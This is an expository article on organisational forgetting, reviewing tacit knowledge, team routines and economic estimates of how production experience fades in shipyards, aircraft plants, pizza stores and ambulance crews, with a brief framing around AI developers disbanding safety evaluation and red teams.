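# Organisational forgetting: what is lost when trained teams are disbanded or reorganised

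## What a trained team knows and how it can be lost

Organisational forgetting is the unintended loss, over time, of an organisation's ability to do something it once did well. It can happen even when the organisation still has its manuals and most of its staff. Management researchers and economists have studied it mainly in factories and service firms, and psychologists have studied related losses in individuals and small groups. The damage can be severe where an organisation must retain a lesson for years between uses. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, names nuclear energy and health care as fields that depend on high expertise and tolerate few errors.

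AI developers face a version of the same problem. They employ safety evaluators, who test new models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and red teams, who attack the models to find their weaknesses. Since 2023, several developers have dissolved such groups or divided their members among other teams. How much a developer loses by doing this depends on where the group's skill resided.

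### Tacit knowledge and routines

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi (1962) explained in *Tacit Knowing* that she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. If she turned her full attention to the movements, she could no longer ride. Motion studies can identify some of these movements, which helps in training, but a learner who has mastered each movement must still find the knack of combining them.

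Polanyi held that much intellectual skill works in the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student cannot diagnose from the list until she has practised at the bedside under a teacher. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but can describe it only in terms that would fit millions of others. Similarly, members of any team whose job is to make judgements may reliably spot that something is wrong without being able to say which signs they used.

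Some skills are more tacit than others. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, pointed out that elementary algebra is easier to convey in words than carpentry, and carpentry easier than gymnastics. They also noted that people on the ground have occasionally talked an untrained person through landing a small plane by radio, so with a strong enough incentive people can put a surprising amount into words. But a performance may run faster than anyone can speak, or depend on conditions the performer has never noticed. Most swimmers, for example, do not know that they stay afloat partly by keeping extra air in their lungs. It is also hard to convey in writing both the details and the relations between them at once. Nelson and Winter argued that the important question in practice is how much effort it takes to put know-how into words, and that a good deal of what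 could in principle be written down stays tacit because the effort is too great.

A routine is a repeated pattern of work that several people carry out, each knowing only a part of it. No one needs to understand the whole process, and in a complex organisation no one does. Nelson and Winter illustrated the idea with a crane. One worker sees that the hook must come a little lower and signals by hand to the crane operator, who lowers it. The first worker's judgement and signal are useless unless the operator understands the signal. In a larger organisation the signals take many forms. A worker on an assembly line knows what to do next from the half-assembled car that arrives at the station, and newcomers have to learn what words such as "promptly" or "too hot" mean in that organisation.

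Nelson and Winter concluded that organisations largely "remember by doing". Carrying out a routine keeps each member's skills fresh and the members' responses coordinated. They also described a routine as a truce between supervisors and staff, whose interests differ. The two sides have settled how much work gets done and who decides what, mostly without stating the terms. A new team therefore has to settle these terms as well as learn its tasks.

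Routines also let people benefit from events they never saw. Levitt and March (1988) observed that people can learn the lessons of experience from a routine without learning the history behind them. This is efficient, but a newcomer may carry out a check correctly for years without knowing which past failure it guards against, and so may misjudge whether it is safe to drop.

Nelson and Winter meant their account for organisations that supply visibly the same goods or services over long periods, such as primary schools or makers of hand tools, and they warned that research laboratories do not fit it neatly. An AI evaluation group resembles a laboratory in that its subject changes with every new model, so findings from assembly lines may only partly apply to it.

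### Where the skill resides

An organisation's skill can reside in individuals, the relations between them, routines, documents and tools. The Steinway & Sons piano factory in New York had examples of all five. In 1981 the journalist Michael Lenehan followed one concert grand through the factory and looked for the master plan from which the workers were building it, but he did not find one (Lenehan, 1982, *The Making of a Steinway Grand*).

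Some of the knowledge was in individual workers' memories. The man who glued together the core of the piano's top had learned from his foreman that the last board on the bass side had to be maple, because poplar is too weak to hold the hinges. The men who later veneered the top and attached the hinges did not need to know this. Other details were on paper. One construction order set the diameter of the tuning-pin holes at 0.255 inches in winter and 0.253 in summer, and only the foreman of the department that bored the holes had a copy.

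Much of the knowledge was built into the tools. Workers levelled the keyboard with a long wooden ruler whose lower edge was slightly arched. This set the middle keys, which sag after years of playing, one thirty-second of an inch higher than the end ones. A worker could set the keys as the designer wished without noticing the curve. But equipment preserves a skill only for people who know how to use it. Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi's account of a new machine he watched in Hungary, which was meant to blow electric lamp bulbs. It failed for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was running successfully in Germany.

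Several people worked together, by routine, to glue in the soundboard, the thin wooden panel that amplifies the strings. The hot glue was useless once it began to cool, so they had to work quickly. The craftsman in charge, Valentine Toussaint, closed his window against the draught. The man at the next station closed his own window and came over with a glue bucket. As Toussaint went to fetch the board, two more workers appeared, one pulling a cart of more than forty clamps. They finished within a couple of minutes, and Lenehan saw no signal pass between them.

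Members of a trained team also learn who knows what and whom to rely on for which task. Psychologists call this shared understanding the group's transactive memory. Experimenters have tested its importance by training people together and then separating them.

The weakness of such an arrangement showed when Steinway decided to revive the model K, a 52-inch upright piano it had dropped years before. The company had no drawings of it, so John Bogyos, an engineer with fifty-one years at the firm, brought in his own, took it apart and drew the pieces. He worried that he would copy any faults along with the design. The soundboard looked wrong to him because it seemed to be the same thickness all over, whereas piano makers had always thinned theirs in places to make them more flexible. Bogyos consulted the records of Steinway's sister factory in Hamburg, which had once built the same model, and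 an old foreman lent him a notebook with pictures of where to thin the board. Bogyos then drilled holes in his own piano and found the thinning there too.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used this episode in 1990 to illustrate how organisations lose knowledge. It is a good example because the company's files had no drawing of the missing piece, and close inspection of the finished product had not revealed it. Bogyos also needed to know enough about soundboards to suspect that something was missing. Still, this is a journalist's account of one recovery, and the conditions were favourable. Steinway had never stopped making pianos, a sister factory had kept records, and a man with half a century of experience still worked there. The account does not measure what the search cost, or what a company without those advantages would have lost for good.

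Steinway still had difficulty even with the drawings. Bogyos made a precise drawing of a metal bar for the revived piano, and an outside foundry produced several prototypes from it, but Steinway rejected them all. The foundry had left a sliver of excess metal on one corner, which would hardly matter on a truck part but was enough to soften one of the piano's eighty-eight notes.

### Forgetting and unlearning

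Some losses are deliberate. In *Remembrance of Things Past?*, Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004) developed a theory of organisational forgetting from case studies of international alliances. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, which they wrote with Thomas Lawrence for MIT Sloan Management Review, classifies forgetting by whether it is accidental or intended and whether the knowledge is new or well established. "Memory decay" is the accidental loss of established knowledge, and "failure to capture" is the accidental failure to retain new knowledge. "Unlearning" is deliberately getting rid of established knowledge, and "avoiding bad habits" is keeping unwanted new knowledge from taking hold.

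An organisation may have good reasons to unlearn. Old know-how can keep a firm using methods that no longer suit its market, and an article in MIT Sloan Management Review adds that a firm may pick up bad habits from a partner. Skill can also be an obstacle, because people use it without deliberating. Nelson and Winter describe an American driver in England who steers to the right when facing oncoming traffic. Training made that reaction fast and reliable, but the driver would be safer in England without it.

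Researchers use the word "forgetting" in different ways. Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020) reviewed the literature in *Organizational forgetting Part I* and found it scattered across disciplines and methods, with both accidental and purposeful loss called forgetting. Broekema uses the word only for unintended loss, which leaves "unlearning" for deliberate loss. The narrower usage is clearer, but forgetting in this sense is not always harmful. Broekema points out that lessons go out of date and that an organisation can hold only so many.

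A single decision can cause both deliberate unlearning and unintended forgetting. Managers who close a team because they consider its approval process too slow mean to unlearn the process. If the same people also knew how to recognise a certain kind of fault, the organisation forgets that too, without anyone deciding it should. So a manager's sincere statement that a reorganisation was intentional does little to establish what the organisation lost.

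### Four events that are easy to confuse

People speak of "losing a team" when they mean quite different things.

In gradual turnover, members leave one at a time and others take their places. This often does little harm, since a supervisor may know the job or the organisation may be able to hire someone who does. According to Nelson and Winter, the danger arises when only one employee has some important and peculiar piece of knowledge. If that person leaves without warning, the successor must work out the job almost from scratch, using the remaining clues and the advice of neighbours who may be trying to reshape the role to suit themselves. If the employee gives notice, they can train a successor, but the result depends on how tacit the knowledge is, whether the training period resembles the full job, and whether the employee wants the successor to do well. Even so, the rest of the team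 is still working, and a newcomer can learn by fitting in with it.

Nelson and Winter compared a working routine to a template that lets an organisation copy a process too complex for any one person to understand. When most of a team leaves at once, the organisation loses that template. Those who remain still have the documents, the tools and their knowledge of their own parts of the work.

When a team is split up by reassignment, its members stay with the organisation but move to different teams, so a staff count shows no loss. Yet the crane signaller now works with people who do not read his signals. At first, the organisation loses only the fit between members. In principle it can restore that fit by bringing them back together, but this gets harder as they forget the old work and take on new duties.

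A team that stays together can also lose its skill if it stops practising. Nelson and Winter noted that people perform a skill less smoothly when they use it briefly every year or two than when they use it five days a week. In a group, one member's lapse also disrupts the others, because it creates a situation that their routine doesn't cover. Drills help, but they are costly and never provide quite as good practice as the real work.

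Different bodies of evidence bear on these events:

| Event | What the organisation keeps at first | What it loses | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual turnover | Most members and a working routine | The leaver's own knowledge | Factory output records; studies of staff turnover |
| Mass departure | Documents, tools and a few members | Most individual skill and most working relations | Studies of layoffs and departures; histories of rebuilt capabilities |
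| Reassignment | Every member's individual skill | Working relations and joint practice | Experiments that separate trained groups; studies of how long colleagues have worked together |
| End of practice | Members and their relations | Nothing at once, then skill as time passes | Research on skill decay; production records after interruptions |

Real cases usually involve more than one cause of loss. When a company moves engineers to other projects, they usually stop practising their old task the same day, and the reorganisation often prompts some of them to resign in the following months. A plant that cuts production also tends to lose workers, so estimates of the rate of loss based on factory records may combine the effects of departures and idleness.

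## How fast production experience fades

Most of the figures on organisational forgetting come from factories, which record their output and labour hours. Economists have long used these records to estimate how much cheaper production becomes with experience. Since 1990 some have also estimated how quickly that experience loses its value when output falls. Their estimates range from an almost total loss within a year to no loss at all, and two of the estimates that differ most come from the same wartime shipyards.

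### From the learning curve to a stock of experience

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright showed that aircraft makers needed less labour, material and overhead per airframe as total output grew. Engineers came to speak of a "20 per cent learning curve", meaning that each doubling of total output cuts the inputs per unit by 20 per cent. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second takes 800 and the fourth 640. Thompson (2012) noted in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his results a learning curve. Costs can fall as output accumulates for reasons other than learning, such as better machinery.

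As a formula, the hours of labour needed for the next unit are

L = A × K^θ

where K is the firm's experience, A is the number of hours when K equals one, and θ is a negative number that sets how steeply hours fall. Doubling K multiplies the hours by 2^θ, so a 20 per cent learning curve corresponds to a θ of about −0.32.

In the traditional version, K is the number of units the firm has built so far. It can never fall, and a unit built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found this implausible for a company such as Boeing. Few of the people who built 747s in the early 1970s were likely to still work there decades later, so those aircraft should affect current costs less than more recent ones.

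Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dealt with this in 1990 by letting the stock of experience shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the output of the current period and λ is the retention factor, the share of the previous period's stock that still counts. If λ is 1, nothing fades and the formula reduces to the old learning curve. If λ is below 1, the organisation is forgetting, because it must keep producing merely to hold its stock level. Writing the sum out shows how the weights fall with age:

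K(t) = q(t) + λq(t−1) + λ²q(t−2) + λ³q(t−3) + …

Suppose a workshop builds ten units a month and its λ is 0.9 a month. Its stock of experience is 10 after the first month, 19 after the second and 27.1 after the third. The stock keeps rising towards 100, but more slowly each month. At 100, the workshop would gain and lose ten units' worth of experience each month, so it would stop improving. In general, the ceiling is q/(1−λ), which is four months of output when λ is 0.75 and twenty-five months when it is 0.96.

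A plant that stops production gains no new experience, so after n months it keeps λ^n of its stock, where λ is the fraction it retains each month. The half-life, the time taken to lose half the stock, is log 0.5 divided by log λ. Keeping 96 per cent each month leaves 61 per cent after a year, while keeping 96 per cent each week leaves only 12 per cent.

The model uses a single number for several kinds of loss, which Benkard lists as staff leaving the company or the region, people forgetting what they learned, and routines going unused. David and Brachet (2011) explain in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* that the model also implicitly assumes that the experience of people who have left counts as much as that of people who stayed, and fades at the same rate.

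Economists can estimate λ only where production has been uneven. When output is steady, fast learning with some forgetting looks much like slower learning with none. In Benkard's example, the same data fit either a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 per cent rate with 5 per cent forgetting. Most early aircraft studies used data from military contracts, where output tends to be steady, and this may be why their results fitted the traditional learning curve so well.

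### Shipyards and pizza franchises

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied 13 American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated λ, the share of experience a yard retains from one month to the next, at 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped production would lose half its experience in under two and a half months and have only 3.2 per cent left after a year.

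López and Suñé recount in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that hiring and firing did not contribute significantly to the changes in productivity, even though wartime yards hired and lost workers constantly. The very large loss therefore has no identified cause. The yards may have lost knowledge that lay in how workers coordinated, which a count of arrivals and departures would miss, or the low λ may have reflected something other than forgetting.

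The next estimate came from *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995), which followed 36 pizza stores owned by ten franchisees in south-western Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as a store gained experience, but that experience faded rapidly. The researchers suggested that high staff turnover might be the cause but, according to López and Suñé, could not confirm this either.

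Benkard puts the retention factors from the pizza-store and shipyard studies between 0.75 and 0.85 and concludes that only 5 to 15 per cent of experience survived from year to year. That is roughly right if the factors are monthly. But the pizza data were weekly, and if the pizza factor is weekly too, the stores lost experience much faster. At 0.85 a week, a store that closed for three months would keep about 12 per cent of its experience, and after a year almost none.

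### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard's own estimate is much milder and is based on unusually detailed records of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built in California between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed supplied figures for the direct labour that went into each aircraft, excluding wings and other large parts that it bought from subcontractors. Benkard had complete figures for 238 of the 250 aircraft built. The airline market was volatile in those years, and annual output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft, which provided the kind of variation needed to estimate λ.

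At first the hours fell much as Wright would have expected. Aircraft number 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to another peak at number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. A traditional learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft very well, with a learning rate of 30 per cent. It fits the full series badly because hours on such a curve can only fall as the manufacturer gains experience.

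Benkard then added one parameter, λ, to let experience fade in the model. It is the share of experience retained from one month to the next. Adding it reduced the sum of squared errors, which measures how far the model is from the data, from 12.9 to 2.9. The preferred estimate of λ was 0.96, so 61 per cent of Lockheed's experience would survive a year without production, and the half-life was about 17 months. In several alternative versions of the model, λ was between 0.946 and 0.954, so 51 to 57 per cent would survive a year.

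Experience makes a firm more efficient, but greater efficiency also lets a firm build and sell more. To isolate the effect of experience, Benkard used only the variation in output that resulted from conditions outside Lockheed's control, such as world economic growth and the prices of oil and aluminium.

Even a 39 per cent loss in a year seems high for people who build aircraft. Benkard pointed to how rarely workers repeated some tasks and to a clause in the union contract. An aircraft took 7 to 15 months to complete, and workers could spend up to four weeks on a single assembly. The contract also gave workers "bumping rights". When Lockheed laid people off, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could displace others in turn. When it expanded, it had to fill openings from within where possible, even if workers needed retraining. One vacancy could move as many as ten people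 into unfamiliar jobs, so the firm could lose experience even if no individual had forgotten anything.

Lockheed also changed the product in 1978, when it began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo layout. The same workers built both versions in the same plants, yet Benkard estimated that only about 70 per cent of production tasks carried over. The first -500 took roughly 25 per cent more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. Benkard treats 70 per cent as an upper limit for an entirely different aircraft, though this estimate was the least stable in the model and ranged up to 79 per cent in other versions of the model.

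The new version also shows how easily an analyst can overestimate forgetting. Lockheed introduced it when labour hours were already rising. When Benkard assumed that all experience carried over to it, he estimated λ at 0.952, because some of the difficulty of building an unfamiliar aircraft was counted as forgetting. Allowing for partial carry-over raised λ to 0.960, which increases the share of experience retained over a year from 55 to 61 per cent.

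Benkard tested several other explanations for the rise in hours:

- **A strike.** Machinists struck during the last three months of 1977. But production was already very low at the time, and the later peak in hours came more than two years after the strike. Variables for the strike had small and insignificant effects.
- **Idle workers.** Firms sometimes keep staff on in a slump, which raises the hours per unit. Hours should then have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high.
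- **The cost of speeding up.** Newspapers reported that Lockheed had great difficulty in raising production after 1978. A variable for changes in the production rate explained little, and its effect disappeared once the model allowed for forgetting.
- **Building two versions at once.** This was the strongest rival. A traditional learning curve with a one-off rise in hours after the arrival of the -500 left a sum of squared errors of 2.4, against 2.3 for the full forgetting model.

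Benkard rejected the last explanation because of the timing. The hours began rising before the new version appeared and kept rising for about two years afterwards, although Lockheed added no further versions. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the shape of one curve from one company, and the two models fit the data almost equally well overall.

If λ is below 1, the pace of work matters as well as its total amount. Benkard simulated a programme that built a single version of an aircraft. The average aircraft took about 374,000 hours when the programme built 20 a year, and 325,000 when it built 40 a year for half as long. The traditional learning curve predicts no difference between the two. Industry executives told Benkard that changes to the production process, even those meant to improve efficiency, could set productivity back because they upset workers' routines. Lockheed moved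 production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice, once in the middle of a production run, with disastrous effects, and once between two runs, with very little effect.

### A worked example: production stops for six months

Suppose a unit has produced at a steady rate for long enough to reach its ceiling, and each product takes 100 hours. It then stops and later resumes the same work. The table uses Benkard's exponent, θ = −0.63, in every case, so the results differ only because of λ. With this exponent, hours per product fall by about 35 per cent when experience doubles.

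| Length of stop | Experience left, λ = 0.75 a month | Hours for the next unit | Experience left, λ = 0.96 a month | Hours for the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 120 | 96% | 103 |
| 3 months | 42% | 172 | 88% | 108 |
| 6 months | 18% | 297 | 78% | 117 |
| 12 months | 3.2% | 880 | 61% | 136 |

After a six-month stop, the shipyard factor leaves 0.75^6, or about 0.18, of the earlier experience. Raising 0.18 to the power −0.63 gives 2.97, so the first unit after the restart takes almost three times as long as before. The aircraft factor leaves 0.96^6, or about 0.78, so the first unit takes about 17 per cent longer.

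These figures also depend on how steep the learning curve is. With Wright's gentler exponent of −0.32, a six-month stop raises the hours by 74 per cent at λ = 0.75 and by 8 per cent at λ = 0.96. When λ is low, organisations that learned the most from practice therefore lose the most from a stop, but they need only a few months of output to return to their ceiling.

The figure of 880 hours is not credible. A plant that builds 20 aircraft a year with λ = 0.75 can never accumulate as much as seven aircraft's worth of experience. After a year's stop it would have 0.2 of an aircraft's worth left, less than it had after finishing its first. The formula then predicts that the next aircraft will take longer than the first one did, even if the plant still has its tools, its drawings and some of its foremen. The model sets no minimum for the knowledge these preserve, so it is a poor guide to long stops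 when λ is low.

### The challenge to the estimates

The economist Peter Thompson re-examined the shipyards using better records. His earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), had used documents from the US National Archives to reconstruct the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of their ships. Estimates of how fast the yards learned were sensitive to the new equipment figures. The yards had also achieved part of their apparent productivity gain at the expense of quality. Some of the gain that economists had attributed to learning therefore came from investment or less careful work.

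Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archival data to estimate how fast production experience faded. The records were detailed enough to control for changes in product mix, test other forms of the learning curve and examine the role of labour turnover. The estimated rates of forgetting were far below earlier ones, and Thompson concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

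The product mix matters for the same reason as the L-1011-500. When a yard switches to an unfamiliar or more complicated vessel, its hours per ship go up. If an economist treats all ships as alike, the yard appears to become less productive as it gains experience, and the standard model can account for that only with a λ below 1. Thompson's result seriously weakens the case for the figure of 0.75. It draws on more complete evidence from the same industry and the same war, so a peculiarity of shipbuilding cannot explain the difference.

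The aircraft estimate is also disputed. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that economists had overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations work at least as well. In the 1980s, Nickelsburg and Pilarski were economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival of Lockheed, where they analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner. They therefore had inside knowledge of what happens on an assembly line when production slows.

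Morris Kleiner and his co-authors first looked at strikes, as Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. During a strike, assembly workers get out of practice while supervisors and managers take their places on the line. For both the MD-80 and the L-1011 aircraft, costs rose slightly just before and after a strike and soon returned to their usual level. They should have stayed high if the organisation as a whole had forgotten quickly. Kleiner and his co-authors attributed the small rise to individual workers being out of practice.

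This is good evidence that a plant can withstand a short interruption when its people come back. It is weaker evidence about layoffs, because laid-off workers may never return, and layoffs followed by retraining were central to Benkard's explanation. Even with λ at 0.96 a month, a three-month stop would raise labour hours by only 8 per cent, as in the table above. A small, brief rise in costs after a strike is therefore evidence against a λ of 0.75, but is compatible with a value close to Benkard's figure.

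Kleiner and colleagues also built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance, all of which earlier models had left out. Grounded aircraft can raise a factory's costs because an airline that needs a spare part may demand that the manufacturer take it from an unfinished plane, and workers then have to install a replacement later. The model's estimates closely matched the actual costs of the MD-80, including when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. Kleiner and colleagues saw no need to include forgetting to explain that rise.

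Applying the model to the L-1011 was harder because the researchers had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure. Including strikes and shortages again reduced the estimated role of forgetting, but this result is only as reliable as the substitute measure. The researchers concluded that forgetting had a "much smaller role" than earlier work suggested, a weaker claim than Thompson's for the shipyards.

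Evidence from a car plant also raises doubt about whether workers hold the experience in the first place. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant, where learning took place at hundreds of separate processes along the line. They found that workers were an important channel for this learning but did not retain most of the knowledge, which was consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might notice that a part keeps going in crooked. If the plant then changes the fixture that holds the part, the next person at that station benefits without having learned anything.

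The study did not estimate a retention factor, so it does not directly contradict Benkard. It suggests that the harm from losing workers depends on how much of their learning the plant has already built into its equipment and procedures. Benkard distinguishes between industries in a similar way. In chemical processing and semiconductors, most learning consists of engineers adjusting the process, while in aircraft and shipbuilding it consists mainly of workers getting better at their tasks through repetition. Layoffs would therefore probably do more damage in an aircraft plant than in a chemical works, even if their learning curves were equally steep.

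### Why output records cannot settle the dispute

Forgetting is hard to isolate because it tends to appear alongside other production problems. A manufacturer that wins new orders after a slump has to raise output. If it forgot during the slump, its hours per unit will be high. But it will also be hiring beginners, pressing suppliers who have cut their own capacity, and perhaps launching a new version of the product to attract customers. Each of these can also raise hours per unit, so it is hard to tell from a record of hours and output how much of the increase is due to forgetting. Lockheed faced several of these difficulties in the late 1970s.

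More data of the same kind would help only a little. Benkard had a figure for nearly every aircraft, yet a model without forgetting fitted almost as well as the preferred one. The findings of Kleiner and his co-authors also depend on their choice of variables. A measure of parts shortages may capture some of the effect of forgetting, since a disorganised plant is likely to run short of parts more often. A model without such a measure will attribute some of the effect of shortages to forgetting.

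An analyst cannot tell from λ alone what happened inside a firm, even if it is certainly below 1. López and Suñé studied a line at a food company where workers cut salted cod with mechanical saws, and recorded who was on the line in each of 225 shifts. The fish was perishable and demand was sharply seasonal, so the company hired temporary workers for its busy periods. Beginners worked slowly near the blade for fear of injury, and productivity fell as they joined. López and Suñé measured experience by the number of shifts a person had worked in the job, up to a maximum of 100. If three beginners join three workers who have reached the maximum, average experience halves at once, although nobody has left or forgotten anything. In company-level records, this dilution can look like faded experience. Analysts need records of individual workers to separate it from the loss of people who leave and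 the decline of skill in those who stay.

Hours per unit are also an incomplete measure of performance because they leave out quality. The Liberty yards became faster partly by building worse ships. Conversely, a plant that starts to inspect its work more carefully will need more hours, and an economist with no data on quality may mistake the increase for forgetting.

Some conclusions hold whichever side of the dispute is right. Costs do not always fall as output accumulates, since the L-1011 took more labour in its later years, whatever the reason. Thompson's work makes it unsafe to use the shipyard estimate, that 75 per cent of experience survives each month, as a rule of thumb. The same applies to the yearly survival rate of 3.2 per cent derived from it. For aircraft, some forgetting probably remains after allowing for shortages and strikes, but Benkard's figure of 39 per cent a year is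 better read as a high estimate than a settled one.

No single retention factor is likely to hold across industries. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters everywhere. He noted that economists had reported it in shipbuilding, aircraft production and franchises, which all involved labour-intensive work, learning by individual workers and fairly high turnover. Hours per unit would be a poor measure of whether a safety evaluation group at an AI developer can still find a dangerous flaw, and neither 0.75 nor 0.96 is an estimate of how fast such a group forgets.

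## What is lost through departures and lack of practice

David and Brachet replaced the single retention factor of the factory studies with two, one for experience that left with departing staff and one for experience that faded among staff who stayed. They could separate the two because they followed individual ambulance crews in Mississippi. When a paramedic left, the company lost almost twice as much of her experience through the departure itself as through ordinary fading. Psychologists have studied fading more directly, by training people and testing them again after a break.

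### A model with leavers and stayers

David and Brachet apply the factory retention model to each worker, counting experience in trauma calls and measuring λ per quarter. The company's experience then has four parts:

E(t) = λS + N + γL + μH

S is the past experience of the staff who stayed, and N is the experience they have added this quarter. L is the experience of all departed staff that the company still retained last quarter, and H is the experience new hires have added since they arrived. The company keeps a share γ (gamma) of the leavers' experience each quarter, perhaps because colleagues copied their methods or managers wrote them down. μ is the value of a new hire's call compared with a veteran's.

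The older factory model is the special case in which γ equals λ and μ equals 1.

When someone leaves, the company loses a share 1 − γ of that person's experience over the next quarter. It would have lost 1 − λ even if the person had stayed, because experience fades. The difference, λ − γ, is the turnover effect.

### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

Mississippi's health department has collected a record of every ambulance call since 1991. David and Brachet used the records of about 613,000 trauma calls up to 2005 to work out how much experience each paramedic had. They then analysed 139,651 calls from 2001 to 2005, for which the records also list the treatment given. These calls were for road crashes, falls, assaults, stabbings and shootings in which at least one injured person reached hospital by road.

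The study measured performance by the time from the crew's alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Crews cannot give definitive treatment in the field, so for a given patient and injury a shorter time is better. Experienced paramedics save time by knowing faster routes, judging sooner how badly someone is hurt and needing less advice by radio. The state did not systematically collect records of patient outcomes, so the study cannot show whether experience saved lives.

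Ambulance work is well suited to this kind of research because experienced crews do not systematically get easier or harder cases. Dispatchers send the nearest available crew, and patients do not choose their paramedic. David and Brachet found that a paramedic's experience was almost unrelated to the type of patient or accident. They also found that experience did not predict how long dispatchers took to alert the crew, which paramedics cannot influence.

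In the fullest version of the model, λ was 0.771 a quarter and γ was 0.369. Skill decay therefore removed about 23 per cent of past experience each quarter, and departure removed another 40 per cent of a leaver's experience. When David and Brachet ignored who had left, as a study of company records must, they estimated a single factor of 0.699, between the two.

The ratio between the two losses is uncertain. When the model did not adjust for differences between patients, injuries and treatments, γ was 0.498 and the two losses were about equal. Even in the fullest version of the model, plausible values of γ range from about 0.22 to 0.51. At the top of that range, the loss from departure would be only slightly larger than the loss from skill decay.

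David and Brachet attribute about 62 per cent of forgetting to turnover. This figure applies when an average paramedic leaves and is replaced by someone with no experience. The share would be 64 per cent if calculated from λ and γ alone. The published figure is slightly lower because the estimated value of new hires' calls was a little higher than that of veterans' calls, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out equal value.

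The next table applies the two rates to a company's existing stock of experience, excluding new calls, which would add to it. In the middle row, half the experience belongs to people who leave at the start.

| Who leaves | Left after one quarter | Left after two quarters | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| Half the staff | 57% | 37% | 19% |
| Everybody | 37% | 14% | 2% |

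The bottom row is probably too optimistic. David and Brachet estimated γ from people who left companies that kept operating, where the remaining colleagues had seen how the leavers did the job. If everybody leaves at once, no colleagues remain to preserve that 37 per cent.

A large loss of experience can have little effect on performance if the learning curve is shallow, so the retention factor alone is a poor guide to how much worse the work gets. On David and Brachet's estimates, a paramedic whose stock of experience halved would take about 2.6 per cent longer over a call, or just under a minute. Benkard found a much steeper learning curve at Lockheed, where halving the stock would raise the labour needed for an aircraft by 55 per cent.

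### Why turnover rates can hide the damage

The Liberty shipyard researchers tested for an effect of hiring and firing by adding rates of hiring and departure to their model, and found no significant effect. David and Brachet tried the same method on the ambulance companies. Companies with high turnover had slower crews, but the difference almost disappeared once the model accounted for the area each company served. This may be because small companies tended to have higher turnover rates and to work in rural areas, where the drive to hospital is long.

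Adding the turnover rates did not change the estimates of λ and γ either. A turnover rate gives the same weight to the loss of a veteran as to the loss of a new recruit, although the veteran takes away far more experience. David and Brachet suggest that studies without records of individuals may therefore have understated the harm from departures. If so, the shipyard result is weak evidence that departures did no harm there.

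Monthly or yearly averages can also hide a sudden change of staff, which López and Suñé could see in their shift-by-shift records of the salted-cod line. At first, about three permanent workers cut the fish at more than 1.2 times management's standard rate. The line then grew to between six and ten people, with temporary workers coming and going, and its efficiency fell to about 0.8 of the standard. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same. A later crew of five or six experienced workers beat the standard again, so crowding was not the cause.

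Efficiency fell in steps, each time another beginner joined. In a later article, *Turnover-induced Forgetting and its Impact on Productivity* (2013), the same researchers concluded that forgetting occurred only in episodes, when staff changed abruptly. Productivity fell after repeated episodes even though the firm's total output kept growing. Their earlier work on the cod line does not fully support that conclusion, because their simulation of the line also included a steady decay of 1 per cent.

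If losses come in steps, a smooth retention curve gets their timing wrong. Suppose half of an experienced team resigns in one week and beginners replace them. A model with a single monthly retention factor spreads the loss over the following year, but the team will be weakest in the first few weeks. The evidence from the cod line applies less to a team that shrinks without hiring, because the fall there came from beginners arriving rather than experts leaving.

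The two studies also differ on what newcomers contribute. David and Brachet could not distinguish the value of a new paramedic's recent calls from that of a veteran's, whereas temporary cod cutters plainly slowed the line. However, paramedics must qualify before their first call, while the temporary cutters started with no experience.

### How fast unused skills fade

The ambulance study's λ measures how much less an old call helped performance than a recent one. It doesn't measure lack of practice alone, because most of the paramedics were still attending trauma calls, about 18 a quarter on average. David and Brachet also looked at idle time directly and found that each extra day since a paramedic's last trauma call added about one second to the next one.

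Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined the results of 52 earlier articles in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and were later retested. They measured the loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores differ. People retested within a day had lost almost nothing. After more than a year, the loss was about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. A loss of 1.4 means the average person did worse than roughly 92 per cent of people had done straight after training.

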